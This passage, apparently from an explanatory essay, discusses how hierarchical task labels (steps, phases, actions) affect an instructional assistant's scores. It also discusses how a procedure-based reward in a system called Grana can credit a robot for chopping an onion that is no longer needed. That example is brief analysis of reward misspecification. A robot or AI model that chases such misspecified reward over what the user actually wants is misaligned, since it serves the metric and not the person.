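The levels contributed unequally to a score for giving good instructions at the right time. One model scored 44.6 when trained on steps alone, 46.4 with phases added, 55.0 with actions added, and 56.3 with both. Lee and colleagues suggest that actions help the assistant tell when a step is finished, while phases explain what the step is for. If so, knowing the actions within a step was much more useful here than knowing the step's purpose. That makes sense for an assistant that mainly has to judge when to speak,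 because it can tell that an onion is fully chopped without knowing that the onion is for soup.

The choice of videos also made purposes easier to handle. A language model first used captions to screen the recordings for a clear goal and a recognisable outcome, and was instructed to guess the goal. A recording that could equally show cooking or knife practice might never have passed this screening. The later stages take the goal as given, so a wrong goal could change which actions they keep. If the goal were "tidy the kitchen", they would keep the action involving the breakfast spoon but might drop the one involving the knife.

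### Who names the task

Once someone has named the task, a hierarchy can correct the mistake of treating an intermediate state as the finish, but it doesn't show whether the task was named correctly. If a user gives Grana a list with one item, "chop the onion", the chopped onion scores 1 again. An assistant trying to learn what the woman wants has to work out whether the one-item list or the five-step list is right. In these systems, that choice comes from a user's instruction, the final frames of the demonstrations or a language model's guess.

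Even when a task is named correctly, a robot can be rewarded for the wrong things. Grana measures whole-task progress by how much of the user's specified procedure is complete, which isn't the same as whether the user got what they wanted from it. Suppose a neighbour brings a pot of soup while the onion is still whole. The soup-maker in the earlier example would accept it. A robot following the five-step list might get no reward for accepting, because later steps don't count until the chopping is done. It would get 0.2 for chopping the onion, even though the soup no longer needs to be made.

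A designer could fix this by extending the rule for parcels whose labels already face up, so that soup on the table earns credit for every earlier step. That would suit the soup-maker but not the tidy cook, who would rather chop the onion. The two women could have identical labels at every level, from the goal to the smallest action, so the designer would have to know which of them the robot was working for.
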